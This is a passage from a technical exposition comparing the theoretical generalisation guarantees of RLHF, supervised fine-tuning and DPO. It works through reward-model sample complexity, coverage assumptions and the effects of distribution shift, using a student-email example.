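# Generalisation guarantees for RLHF compared with supervised fine-tuning and direct preference methods

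## What is being compared, and what would a guarantee promise?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Developers first train it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of documents. The resulting model can continue almost any text but follows instructions unreliably, so developers then adapt it with a much smaller amount of data about what people want. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate answers that people wrote. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model, the reward model, learns from people's comparisons of answers how to score them, and the language model then trains to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the same kind of comparisons, without a separate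 reward model.

All of these methods train a model on a finite sample, and developers then release it to people whose prompts were not in that sample. A generalisation guarantee is a theorem that limits how much worse the trained model can be than the best possible one, given the amount of data and some assumptions. Many practitioners believe that RLHF generalises better than SFT. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, call it widely observed that models trained with SFT alone do worse. They attribute this partly to the reward model and reinforcement learning, which together lead the model to good responses beyond those in the demonstrations. Whether any theorem supports this belief depends heavily on how it defines "generalise".

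### The data

Suppose a student asks the model how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment, an example from Zeng and colleagues. A demonstration is this prompt with one good answer, in this case a polite apology with a reason and a new deadline. A comparison is the prompt with two answers and a label for the better one. Here, the polite reply is labelled better than a curt one that advises the student to say they were busy and let the professor deal with it. SFT uses demonstrations, while RLHF and DPO use comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

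In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe building InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that much of the theory is modelled on, from demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and rankings for about 33,000. For each ranked prompt, a labeller ordered 4 to 9 responses, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons. Comparisons from the same prompt are far from independent. When the team shuffled them together as separate examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. So if a theorem assumes $n$ independent comparisons, it isn't obvious whether InstructGPT's $n$ was 33,000 or something between 200,000 and 1.2 million.

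### The objectives

Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for a whole response and $\pi(y\mid x)$ for the probability of that response under the policy, which is just the language model seen as a rule for choosing responses. SFT looks for the policy that makes the demonstrations most probable, by minimising

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\pi) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \pi(y_i\mid x_i).$$

With unlimited data this amounts to minimising the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the demonstrator's distribution to the policy's. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ the definition is

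$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

which is zero when the two agree and becomes very large if $p$ often produces something that $q$ almost never does. The order matters. SFT puts the demonstrator first, so the policy pays heavily for leaving out anything the demonstrator might write, and much less for adding things of its own.

RLHF begins with the reward model. The usual assumption about the labels is the Bradley-Terry model: there is a true reward $r^*$, and response $y_1$ beats $y_2$ with probability

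$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A reward difference of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance of winning, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. Writing $y_w$ for the winner and $y_l$ for the loser of each comparison, the learned reward $\hat r$ is the one that makes the observed labels most likely, so it minimises

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i})-r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big).$$

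The labels are noisy. InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If every pair of answers had the same reward difference, this agreement rate would imply a difference of about 1.6, and labellers would prefer the better answer in 84% of comparisons.

In this model, comparisons depend only on differences in reward, so adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt doesn't change the likelihood. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *Direct Preference Optimization* that this is harmless, because the constant doesn't change the optimal policy either. The model also assumes a single $r^*$ for everyone. Liu and colleagues note that annotators differ in expertise, attention and values, and that ignoring this can bias the estimated reward. Ouyang and colleagues tested a mild version of this problem by training reward models on four groups of labellers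 and testing them on a fifth, and accuracy fell from 72.4% to 69.6%. This result is reassuring about contractors who passed the same screening test, but it is weaker evidence about the general public.

In its second stage RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,\hat r(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

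Here $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy (usually the SFT model from which training starts) and $\beta>0$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. For any reward $r$ the maximiser has a closed form:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}.$$

The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward. Suppose the two replies to the student are the only possible responses, the reference policy gives the polite one 30% and the curt one 70%, and their rewards are 1 and 0. The optimal policy then gives the polite reply 54% with $\beta=1$, 76% with $\beta=0.5$, and 98% with $\beta=0.2$. A response with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero whatever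 its reward.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, since the sum runs over every possible text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, therefore presents the formula as an idealised calculation that explains the form of the objective. Developers instead approximate the optimum with an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples responses, scores them and adjusts the policy in small steps. Much of the theory nevertheless assumes that training produces the closed-form policy.

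DPO turns the formula around. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The awkward term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels from their difference, and the difference is all that the Bradley-Terry model needs. Substituting into the reward model's loss leaves a loss on the policy itself:

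$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}\right).$$

The two replies illustrate this. At $\beta=0.5$ the optimal probabilities are 0.76 and 0.24, and $0.5\,[\log(0.76/0.3)-\log(0.24/0.7)]$ is 1, which matches the original reward difference. In theory, RLHF and DPO therefore aim for the same policy, but whether they reach the same one depends on what their model classes can represent.

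Methods also differ in when the labels arrive. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates offline RLHF, which has only a fixed set of comparisons, from online RLHF, which gathers more as training proceeds. Online DPO similarly samples pairs from the current policy and gets fresh labels for them, from people or from a reward model. Standard two-stage RLHF is in between because it keeps sampling new responses but relies on a reward model trained on old human judgements, which is why policy drift can do damage.

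### One prompt, one response, one reward

Most of the theorems treat the problem as a contextual bandit. A prompt arrives at random, the policy picks one complete response and receives one reward, and the episode ends. Each prompt is independent of the last. This is closer to practice than it may sound, since Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT's training environment this way.

The bandit view leaves out that a language model writes token by token. The alternative is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of decisions in sequence. In the version in *From r to Q* (2024), the state is the text so far and each action adds a token. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) argues for this version because it allows rewards for single tokens, which the bandit view rules out. But *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that the token-level process reduces to a bandit under the assumptions researchers usually make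 about it, with one reward at the end of the text.

The bandit view probably loses little for single answers that people judge as a whole. It fits long conversations and tool use less well, because the model's response affects what it has to respond to next. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as moving into such settings. Some results do extend to several steps. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) treats the bandit as an MDP of length one and proves bounds of the same form for longer MDPs.

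### The gap that the theorems bound

Let $V(\pi)$ be the average true reward of a policy over prompts from $\rho$, and let $V_\beta(\pi)=V(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, with the divergence also averaged over prompts. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, define two suboptimality gaps:

$$G(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi')-V(\pi),\qquad G_\beta(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}V_\beta(\pi')-V_\beta(\pi).$$

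$G$ is the unregularised gap and $G_\beta$ the regularised one. Both use the true reward $r^*$, so a policy that scores brilliantly on $\hat r$ can still have a large gap. The two replies to the student, with $\beta=0.5$, show how differently the gaps can rank the same policies:

| Policy | True reward | KL from reference | Unregularised gap | Regularised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (30% polite) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
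| Regularised optimum (76% polite) | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Always polite | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0 | 0.14 |

A regularised gap of zero still leaves the model giving the curt reply a quarter of the time. In general, the unregularised gap is at most the regularised one plus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{opt}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi_{\text{opt}}$ is the policy with the highest true reward. As *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) notes, a small enough $\beta$ therefore translates a bound on one gap into a bound on the other. If the best response has 100 tokens, and the reference policy would pick each with probability one half, the KL term is about 69. With rewards between 0 and 1, $\beta=0.01$ then adds 0.69 to the bound, which makes it nearly useless. A useful bound would need something like $\beta=0.001$.

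The regularised gap may still matter, because it matches what training optimises and because closeness to the reference has value that $r^*$ may miss. For example, Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty also keeps responses diverse. But a bound on the regularised gap alone can be much weaker than it looks.

### How to read a bound

A typical result has the form

$$G(\hat\pi)\le C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\quad\text{with probability at least }1-\delta.$$

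Zhu and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for a pessimistic variant of RLHF, which gives lower scores to responses whose reward is uncertain given the data. They assume the reward is linear, $r^*(x,y)=\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi(x,y)$ is a fixed list of $d$ numbers describing the prompt and response (typically the activations just below the language model's last layer) and $\theta$ holds the weights to learn. In practice developers usually retrain the features too, so $d$ stands for the complexity of the reward model rather than its number of parameters.

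The features of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model have $d=4096$. With $\delta=0.05$, the term $\log(1/\delta)$ is only 3, which is negligible beside $d$. If $C$ were 1, 40,000 comparisons would give a bound of 0.32, and halving it would take four times as many. Solving for $n$ gives the sample complexity, the number of examples needed to bring the gap below a chosen $\epsilon$. Here $n\approx C^2d/\epsilon^2$, or about 410,000 comparisons for $\epsilon=0.1$ and $C=1$. But $C$ is rarely 1, because it depends on factors such as the range of the rewards and how well the data cover the relevant responses. These bounds are therefore more useful for predicting how the error scales than for estimating its size.

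For learning with a KL penalty, *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) cites a sample complexity that grows as $1/\epsilon$ instead of $1/\epsilon^2$. At $\epsilon=0.01$, that means 100 samples instead of 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

The 95% probability in such a statement refers to the random draw of the training set, not to the share of prompts on which the model does well. The bound fails for at most 5% of possible training sets. The gap is an average over prompts, so if rewards range from 0 to 1, a model with a gap of 0.1 can still earn a reward of 1 on 90% of prompts and 0 on the rest.

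### Coverage and realisability

These theorems depend mainly on two assumptions. One is coverage, which is how well the training data represent the responses that some other policy would give. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, divide the probability of a prompt and response under the trained policy by their probability under the reward model's training data, then take the root mean square of this ratio over the training data. A value of 1 means a perfect match. In the email example, with the reference policy supplying the training responses, the 76% polite policy scores 1.4 and the always-polite one 1.8, both low enough not to be a concern. If a policy always gives one particular 100-token response, and the reference policy picks each of those tokens half the time, the score is $2^{50}$, or about a quadrillion.

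It therefore matters a great deal which policies a theorem requires the data to cover. Some theorems require coverage of every policy in the class, which is hopeless for language if coverage is measured by ratios like these. Others require only single-policy coverage, meaning coverage of the one policy the learner is meant to match. Linear rewards weaken the requirement further. Nika and colleagues measure coverage by the features in which winning and losing responses differ, so the comparisons need to vary in every relevant direction. Comparisons between polite and curt emails can then inform the model about politeness in a response that nobody sampled, provided the features describe politeness the same way there.

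Realisability means that the model class exactly contains the target, which is the true reward for a class of reward models and the optimal policy for a class of policies. If it doesn't, the class is misspecified, and more data will not remove all of the error. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that theorists commonly assume realisability but that it often fails in practice. One of their examples is InstructGPT, which paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy.

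### Three meanings of "generalise"

The weakest guarantee would promise that the model does well on new prompts from the same distribution. Ouyang and colleagues tested this by splitting their data by customer, so that no test prompt came from anyone in the training set. The older theorems bound the error of the learned reward and then assume that the policy is optimal for that reward on every prompt, including prompts not used in training. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, object that this approach leaves out the reinforcement learning altogether. They analyse a policy trained on $n$ sampled prompts and split its suboptimality gap into parts for concentration (the effect of chance in which prompts are sampled), imperfect optimisation and generalisation to new prompts. However, they assume that the true reward is known.

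Tang and colleagues keep a learned reward but bound a different quantity, the generalisation error, which they define as the difference between a policy's score on its sampled prompts under $\hat r$ and its true value. A small generalisation error means that the training score is close to the policy's true value, but that value may still be low.

A guarantee is harder to give for responses unlike those in the preference data, which a policy starts to produce as it is trained to increase the learned reward. Theorems address this case through coverage. Their bounds grow as the policy moves away from the data, and become infinite if it gives responses that the data could never have contained.

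When people say that RLHF generalises, they usually mean that it transfers to new tasks. InstructGPT followed instructions about code and sometimes in other languages, though both were very rare in its fine-tuning data, which was over 96% English. Gan and colleagues cite experiments by Chu and others in which SFT tended to memorise its training data while reinforcement learning coped with rules it had not seen. The theorems guarantee very little about this kind of transfer. The coverage measure of Tang and colleagues allows the prompts to shift, but only towards prompts that could already have appeared in the reward model's training data, and the bound weakens as those prompts get rarer there. Linear rewards are an exception, because a learner that recovers $\theta$ can compute the reward of every response to every prompt, including those in new tasks. But this works only if the same features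 and weights describe what people want on the new task, which is more or less what we would want the theorem to prove.

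## How many human comparisons does a reward model need?

If rewards are linear in known features, a reward model has only $d$ weights to learn. The bound that later papers usually start from is a lemma of Zhu and colleagues about maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a reward model. Let $u_i=\phi(x_i,y_{w,i})-\phi(x_i,y_{l,i})$ be the difference in features between the winner and loser of comparison $i$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the fitted weights $\hat\theta$ satisfy

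$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma}\le C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}},\qquad \Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n u_iu_i^\top,$$

where $C$ is a universal constant and $\gamma$ depends on the range of the rewards. (This form requires comparisons that vary in every direction in which the weights can differ. Otherwise the bound has an extra term, which can shrink at the same rate.)

The norm on the left, $\|v\|_\Sigma$, is the root mean square of $v^\top u_i$ over the data, so the lemma limits the typical error in predicted reward differences on the pairs that people compared. The error can be larger on other pairs, and a policy that simply maximises $\hat r$ can do badly at any $n$ unless the learner adds pessimism.

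### The proof

The argument combines the curvature of the loss with the size of the noise in the labels. Let $L$ be the reward model's loss. Its second derivative in a direction $v$ is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma'(\theta^\top u_i)\,(v^\top u_i)^2,\qquad \sigma'(z)=\sigma(z)\big(1-\sigma(z)\big).$$

If $\gamma$ is the smallest slope that the sigmoid can have over the permitted reward differences, this curvature is at least $\gamma\|v\|_\Sigma^2$. Now let $\Delta=\hat\theta-\theta^*$. Since $\hat\theta$ minimises the loss, the loss at $\hat\theta$ is no higher than at $\theta^*$, and therefore

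$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\Delta\|_\Sigma^2\le-\nabla L(\theta^*)^\top\Delta\le\|\nabla L(\theta^*)\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}\|\Delta\|_\Sigma.$$

The gradient at the true weights is pure noise, because each comparison contributes $u_i$ times the gap between the label and its true probability, and that gap averages zero and never exceeds 1 in size. The noise adds about $1/n$ to the squared norm in each of $d$ directions, so a concentration inequality bounds the squared norm by a constant times $(d+\log(1/\delta))/n$. Dividing by $\gamma\|\Delta\|_\Sigma$ gives the lemma.

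### The price of one-sided comparisons

Let $R$ be the largest reward difference that the model class allows between two responses. Then

$$\gamma=\frac{1}{2+e^{R}+e^{-R}}.$$

Zhu and colleagues bound the length of the feature vector by $L$ and of the weight vector by $B$, so rewards lie between $-LB$ and $LB$, a range of $R=2LB$. Their printed lemma has $LB$ in the exponent, but its proof and their theorems on split rankings and nonlinear rewards use $2LB$. With the printed exponent, $1/\gamma^2$ is about 91 at $LB=2$ and 22,600 at $LB=5$. With the proof's exponent, it is about 3,200 and 490 million. The smaller figures are correct for reward ranges of $R=2$ and $R=5$.

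| Reward range $R$ | Chance that the best response beats the worst | $1/\gamma$ | $1/\gamma^2$ | $R^7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5 | 26 | 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 9.5 | 91 | 128 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 22,600 | 78,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 490 million | 10 million |

With $d=4096$, $C=1$ and a target error of 0.1, the previous section's count of 410,000 comparisons rises to 37 million at $R=2$ and 9.3 billion at $R=5$.

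The number of comparisons needed does grow exponentially, to some degree, with the size of the reward difference being measured. A response that is 5 points better than its rival loses 67 times in 10,000, and one that is 6 points better loses 25 times. Distinguishing a 5-point difference from a 6-point one therefore takes thousands of comparisons, whereas a few dozen are usually enough to distinguish a difference of 0 from a difference of 1.

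But $\gamma$ is squared partly because the proof combines the smallest possible curvature with the largest possible noise. The curvature and the variance of the label both equal $\sigma'$ for each comparison, so labels are less noisy where the loss is flatter. In large samples the maximum-likelihood error is therefore at most about $\sqrt{d/(\gamma n)}$, which lowers the estimate from 9.3 billion comparisons to 62 million. This still assumes that every comparison is as one-sided as possible. If all of InstructGPT's pairs had the reward difference of 1.6 that its labellers' agreement rate suggests, the factor $1/\gamma$ would fall to about 7.

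Other work reduces the factor by changing which comparisons people make. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to weak opponents, because a new response that is always compared with a poor one wins almost regardless of how good it is. The paper's online algorithm, SE-POPO, trains a policy to beat a fixed opponent, makes that policy the next opponent, and repeats this about $R$ times. Once the opponent comes within one point of the responses under test, converting win rates into rewards introduces a factor of only $20R$. In total, the algorithm needs on the order of $dR^7\log|\mathcal F|/\epsilon^2$ comparisons, where $\mathcal F$ is the set of candidate reward functions.

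This is polynomial in $R$, but as the table shows, $R^7$ only drops below $1/\gamma^2$ at a range of about 7. The main theorem also assumes that win probabilities are linear in known features, although an appendix relaxes this. In tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, SE-POPO reached a win rate of 73.3% on held-out prompts, against 72.4% for online DPO. This 0.9-point gain is in the predicted direction, but it is small given that the method's theoretical advantage is exponential.

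*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) considers a learner that chooses its comparisons and only has to predict which response in each pair is better. To leading order, the learner's label count is within a factor of $1/(8\gamma)$ of the theoretical minimum. This factor is 1.2 at $R=2$ and 19 at $R=5$, so most of the remaining uncertainty concerns strongly one-sided preferences.

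### Are preferences harder to learn from than rewards?

Anyone who knows the rewards can work out the preferences, so preferences contain no more information than rewards and probably less. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) show that in one respect learning from preferences is still surprisingly little harder than learning from rewards. They place an interface between the human and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The interface keeps a list of all reward functions consistent with the labels so far. When the algorithm needs the reward of a new response, the interface checks whether the functions on the list roughly agree on how much better it is than a fixed reference response. If they do, the interface returns that number without requesting a human comparison. Otherwise, people compare the two responses repeatedly, and the interface converts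 the win rate into a reward by inverting the sigmoid and removes the functions that no longer fit.

Suppose the algorithm still finds a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best when its rewards contain errors of up to $g(\epsilon)$. Then it needs exactly as many sampled responses as it would with true rewards, plus a number of human comparisons of order

$$\frac{d_R^2}{\alpha^2 g(\epsilon)^2}.$$

Here $d_R$ is the eluder dimension of the reward class, roughly the number of times a learner can make a badly wrong prediction before it has identified the reward. For linear rewards it is about $d$. The constant $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the sigmoid, the same quantity as $\gamma$.

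So learning from preferences is no harder in terms of responses sampled, but the number of human labels still grows exponentially with the reward range. For language models, saving labels would be more useful than saving samples, because human judgements cost more. The fixed reference response is also the kind of weak opponent that SE-POPO replaces.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) similarly concludes that RLHF is almost no harder than classic reinforcement learning, up to polynomial factors in the number of actions and steps. But the bandit view treats each possible response as an action, which makes the number of actions so large that a polynomial factor isn't reassuring.

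Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, reach the strongest conclusion, that preferences are as statistically efficient as direct observations of reward. Their bound on regret, the total reward lost while learning, holds for general reward classes and avoids the unfavourable dependence on the slope. This is compatible with the number of comparisons needed to estimate a reward difference growing exponentially with its size, because a learner can avoid bad responses without knowing how bad they are. The result requires a learner that picks its own comparisons as labels arrive. Standard two-stage RLHF fits the reward model to a fixed set of comparisons, so it can't seek out comparisons between responses with similar rewards.

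Wang and colleagues also find that some noise in the labels is necessary, because the optimal policy can be impossible to identify if the better response always wins. Perfectly consistent labels show only the order of outcomes, which isn't enough to determine whether a guaranteed middling outcome is better than a gamble between the best and the worst. The learner must also know how win probabilities depend on reward differences. Even with only two candidate formulas, it may be unable to determine the best policy.

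### What comparisons leave undetermined

Even unlimited comparisons determine the reward only up to a constant $c(x)$ added to the score of every response to prompt $x$. This constant doesn't change the optimal policy, because it multiplies both the numerator and $Z(x)$ in the closed-form solution by $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, which cancels. If both replies to the student gain 10 points, the polite one still has a probability of 76% at $\beta=0.5$. The constant does affect comparisons between prompts, so a score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another doesn't show that the model answered the first one better.

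Zhu and colleagues give a small example with linear rewards. One response has features $(1,1)$ and the other $(1,0)$, so their difference is $(0,1)$ and no number of comparisons will reveal the first weight. Coverage measured from the raw features therefore appears infinitely bad. Subtracting the second response's features from both removes the problem, because the first weight doesn't affect which response has the higher reward.

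All this assumes a single unknown constant per prompt. Suppose people compare response A with B, and C with D, but never compare across the two pairs. If the four responses share no features, each pair has its own unknown constant, and the choice between A and C depends on the difference between these constants. For responses that share no features, Zhu and colleagues therefore require the comparisons to link them all into one connected network. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) uses connectivity for the same reason, and reports a result of Pukdee and colleagues that the number of comparisons needed to order responses correctly depends on how well the comparisons connect them and how far apart their rewards are.

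### Does a ranking of nine count as 36 comparisons?

The usual model for rankings is Plackett-Luce. The annotator picks the best of $K$ responses with probabilities proportional to $e^{r^*}$, removes it, and repeats this with the rest until all are ranked. With $K=2$ this is Bradley-Terry. A developer can fit this model directly or, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT, split each ranking into its $K(K-1)/2$ pairs and treat them as ordinary comparisons.

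Zhu and colleagues prove that splitting each ranking into pairs and fitting the whole ranking both converge. For splitting, they obtain the same bound as for pairs, with $n$ as the number of rankings. Under that bound, InstructGPT had $n=33{,}000$, and the extra pairs help only by making the data more varied. The bound for fitting the whole ranking is worse by a factor of $K^4$ under the square root, but Zhu and colleagues think this is because their proof is loose. In large samples, fitting the whole ranking is more accurate than splitting it, and in their simulations its advantage was larger at $K=9$ than at $K=4$.

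Wang and colleagues arrive at a higher count. Under the Plackett-Luce model, pairs that share no response are independent, so a ranking of 9 responses contains 4 independent comparisons and a ranking of 4 contains 2. InstructGPT would then have between 66,000 and 132,000 independent comparisons. They warn that this may be an artefact of the Plackett-Luce model, since a real annotator who sees several copies of the same two responses is unlikely to judge each pair independently.

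*Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) shows that a learner given only the winner among $K$ items can't learn at a faster rate than from pairs. Full rankings carry more information, but *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that they also demand more of annotators. Zhu and colleagues cite advice to compare no more than seven options at once, a limit that InstructGPT's longest rankings exceeded.

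### Larger classes of reward model

For rewards that aren't linear, the size of the model class takes the place of $d$. Suppose first that the class contains $N$ candidate reward functions, including the true one. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) follows the usual route for such problems:

1. The expected loss of a candidate exceeds that of the truth by exactly the average KL divergence between the true label probabilities and the candidate's.
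2. The fitted candidate has the lowest training loss, so its excess expected loss can't be more than twice the largest gap between training loss and expected loss anywhere in the class.
3. A concentration inequality limits this gap for one candidate. To cover all $N$ at once, the proof allows each a failure probability of $\delta/N$, which puts $\log N$ into the bound.

If the class of reward functions is infinite, the covering number replaces $N$. This is the smallest number of functions such that every reward function in the class is close to one of them.

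*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* gives a sharp bound for $N$ candidate reward functions. After $T$ comparisons, the squared errors in the predicted reward differences add up to at most $4e\log(NT/\delta)$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. With a million candidates, 40,000 comparisons and $\delta=0.05$, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.09, which is useful if rewards run from 0 to 1. But a million candidates is a tiny class. Linear rewards with $d=4096$, weights of length at most 1 and a resolution of 0.01 have $\log N\approx 5.3d$, or about 21,700. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 then takes about 24 million comparisons.

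For a network with 6 billion parameters, the size of InstructGPT's reward model, the same arithmetic gives about 35 trillion comparisons. That is tens of millions of times more than InstructGPT had, even counting every pair of ranked responses as a comparison. Yet reward models trained on InstructGPT's data predicted the choices of labellers whose comparisons were not in the training data almost as often as labellers agreed with each other.

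The count is so loose because the $N$ in $\log N$ counts every function the network could represent. Training starts from a pretrained language model that already distinguishes polite emails from curt ones, and it probably explores very few of those functions. The bound doesn't account for this, but it still indicates that a richer class of functions needs more comparisons, all else equal.

A less expressive class of reward functions may not contain the true reward. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) divides the error into a stochastic part and an approximation part, and chooses the network's architecture to balance them. Its bound also improves when few comparisons are close to 50-50, a condition that developers can check from estimated win probabilities. Decisive comparisons make it easier to get the order of rewards right, while close ones, which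 $\gamma$ favours, are the most informative about the size of a reward difference. A greedy policy depends only on the order, whereas RLHF with a KL penalty also depends on the sizes.

### Counting parameters instead of functions

Zhu and colleagues also extend their bound to smooth nonlinear rewards, but the extended bound includes a term that doesn't vanish with more data. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind SE-POPO, remove this term in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their error falls to zero at the rate $\sqrt{d/n}$ without any limit on the complexity of the class, where $d$ is now the number of trainable parameters. For linear rewards, their bound also improves on the one Zhu and colleagues obtain with a fixed regularisation term, though Zhu and colleagues had already noted that the regularisation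 term can shrink with $n$.

Several conditions apply. The true parameters must lie in the search space, which must be small enough, and the sigmoid's smallest slope is still in the denominator. The main condition concerns the matrix

$$\Sigma(\theta^*)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g_ig_i^\top,$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the predicted reward difference in comparison $i$ with respect to all the parameters. Its smallest eigenvalue must be positive, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is empty if it is zero.

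For large reward models, the smallest eigenvalue is zero. A sum of $n$ such terms has rank at most $n$, so the theorem never applies to a network with more parameters than comparisons. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't help with a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. In its attention layers, doubling the query weight matrix and halving the key weight matrix leaves every output unchanged. The gradient in that direction is therefore zero for every possible comparison, which makes the smallest eigenvalue zero too. The theorem can apply if developers freeze most of the network and train a modest number of weights without such redundancies.

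Chen and colleagues test it at about that scale, with an 84-parameter reward model for a simulated running robot. They started with 100 comparisons and an accuracy of 73%, then added 50 more comparisons. Accuracy rose to 77% when they chose the new comparisons at random, and to 96% when they chose them to increase the smallest eigenvalue. This suggests that the eigenvalue is a good guide to which comparisons to collect, at least for very small models.

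### Annotators who don't follow Bradley-Terry

All the counts so far assume that some reward function explains the labels. But suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 73% of the time. Any reward function that fits the first two preferences puts A ahead of C by 2 points, so it predicts that people choose A over C 88% of the time. They actually do so 27% of the time. Wang and colleagues cite 1969 experiments in which Tversky found such cycles in human choices.

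*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that maximum likelihood on such labels converges to a compromise that depends on which pairs people happened to compare. In this example, the fitted rewards are equal if all three pairs are equally common in the data, but the model ranks A first with high confidence if nobody compared C with A. More labels of the same kind only increase confidence in whichever result the data favour.

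The paper proves lower bounds on the number of labels that any procedure needs, including procedures that choose their comparisons, so these limits come from the labels themselves and a better estimator cannot remove them. Inattention is another problem. An annotator who barely reads the responses and picks at random produces the same 50-50 labels as a careful one facing a real tie, so a large dataset may contain very little information about what people would want on reflection.

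For arbitrary preferences, Wang and colleagues do without a reward function and aim for the von Neumann winner, a randomised policy that wins at least half the time on average against any other policy. It always exists, and in the example it chooses A, B and C with probability $1/3$ each. The number of samples needed still grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, but it depends on the complexity of the class of preference functions instead of the reward class, and $\epsilon$ now measures how far the policy is from being a von Neumann winner. The suboptimality gaps $G$ and $G_\beta$ are undefined here because there is no $r^*$ from which to calculate them.

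## What happens when the policy moves away from the data behind the reward model?

No matter how many comparisons a reward model learns from, its error is small only on average, over responses like those people compared. RLHF then trains the policy to give responses that score well, including some whose scores are too high. A scoring error on a response that is rare in the comparisons barely affects the reward model's average error on that data, but it can dominate the new policy's behaviour.

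### The change-of-measure bound

Let $D$ be the distribution of prompts and responses that trained the reward model, $D_\pi$ the distribution that a policy $\pi$ produces, and $e=\hat r-r^*$ the reward model's error. The policy's value under the learned reward differs from its true value by the average of $e$ over $D_\pi$. Tang and colleagues bound this difference using only the root-mean-square (RMS) error over $D$. The argument has three steps:

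1. Let $w=D_\pi/D$ be the ratio of the two probabilities. Then $\mathbb{E}_{D_\pi}[e]=\mathbb{E}_D[w\,e]$, provided that $D$ gives positive probability to everything the policy can produce.
2. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, $|\mathbb{E}_D[w\,e]|\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_D[w^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_D[e^2]}$.
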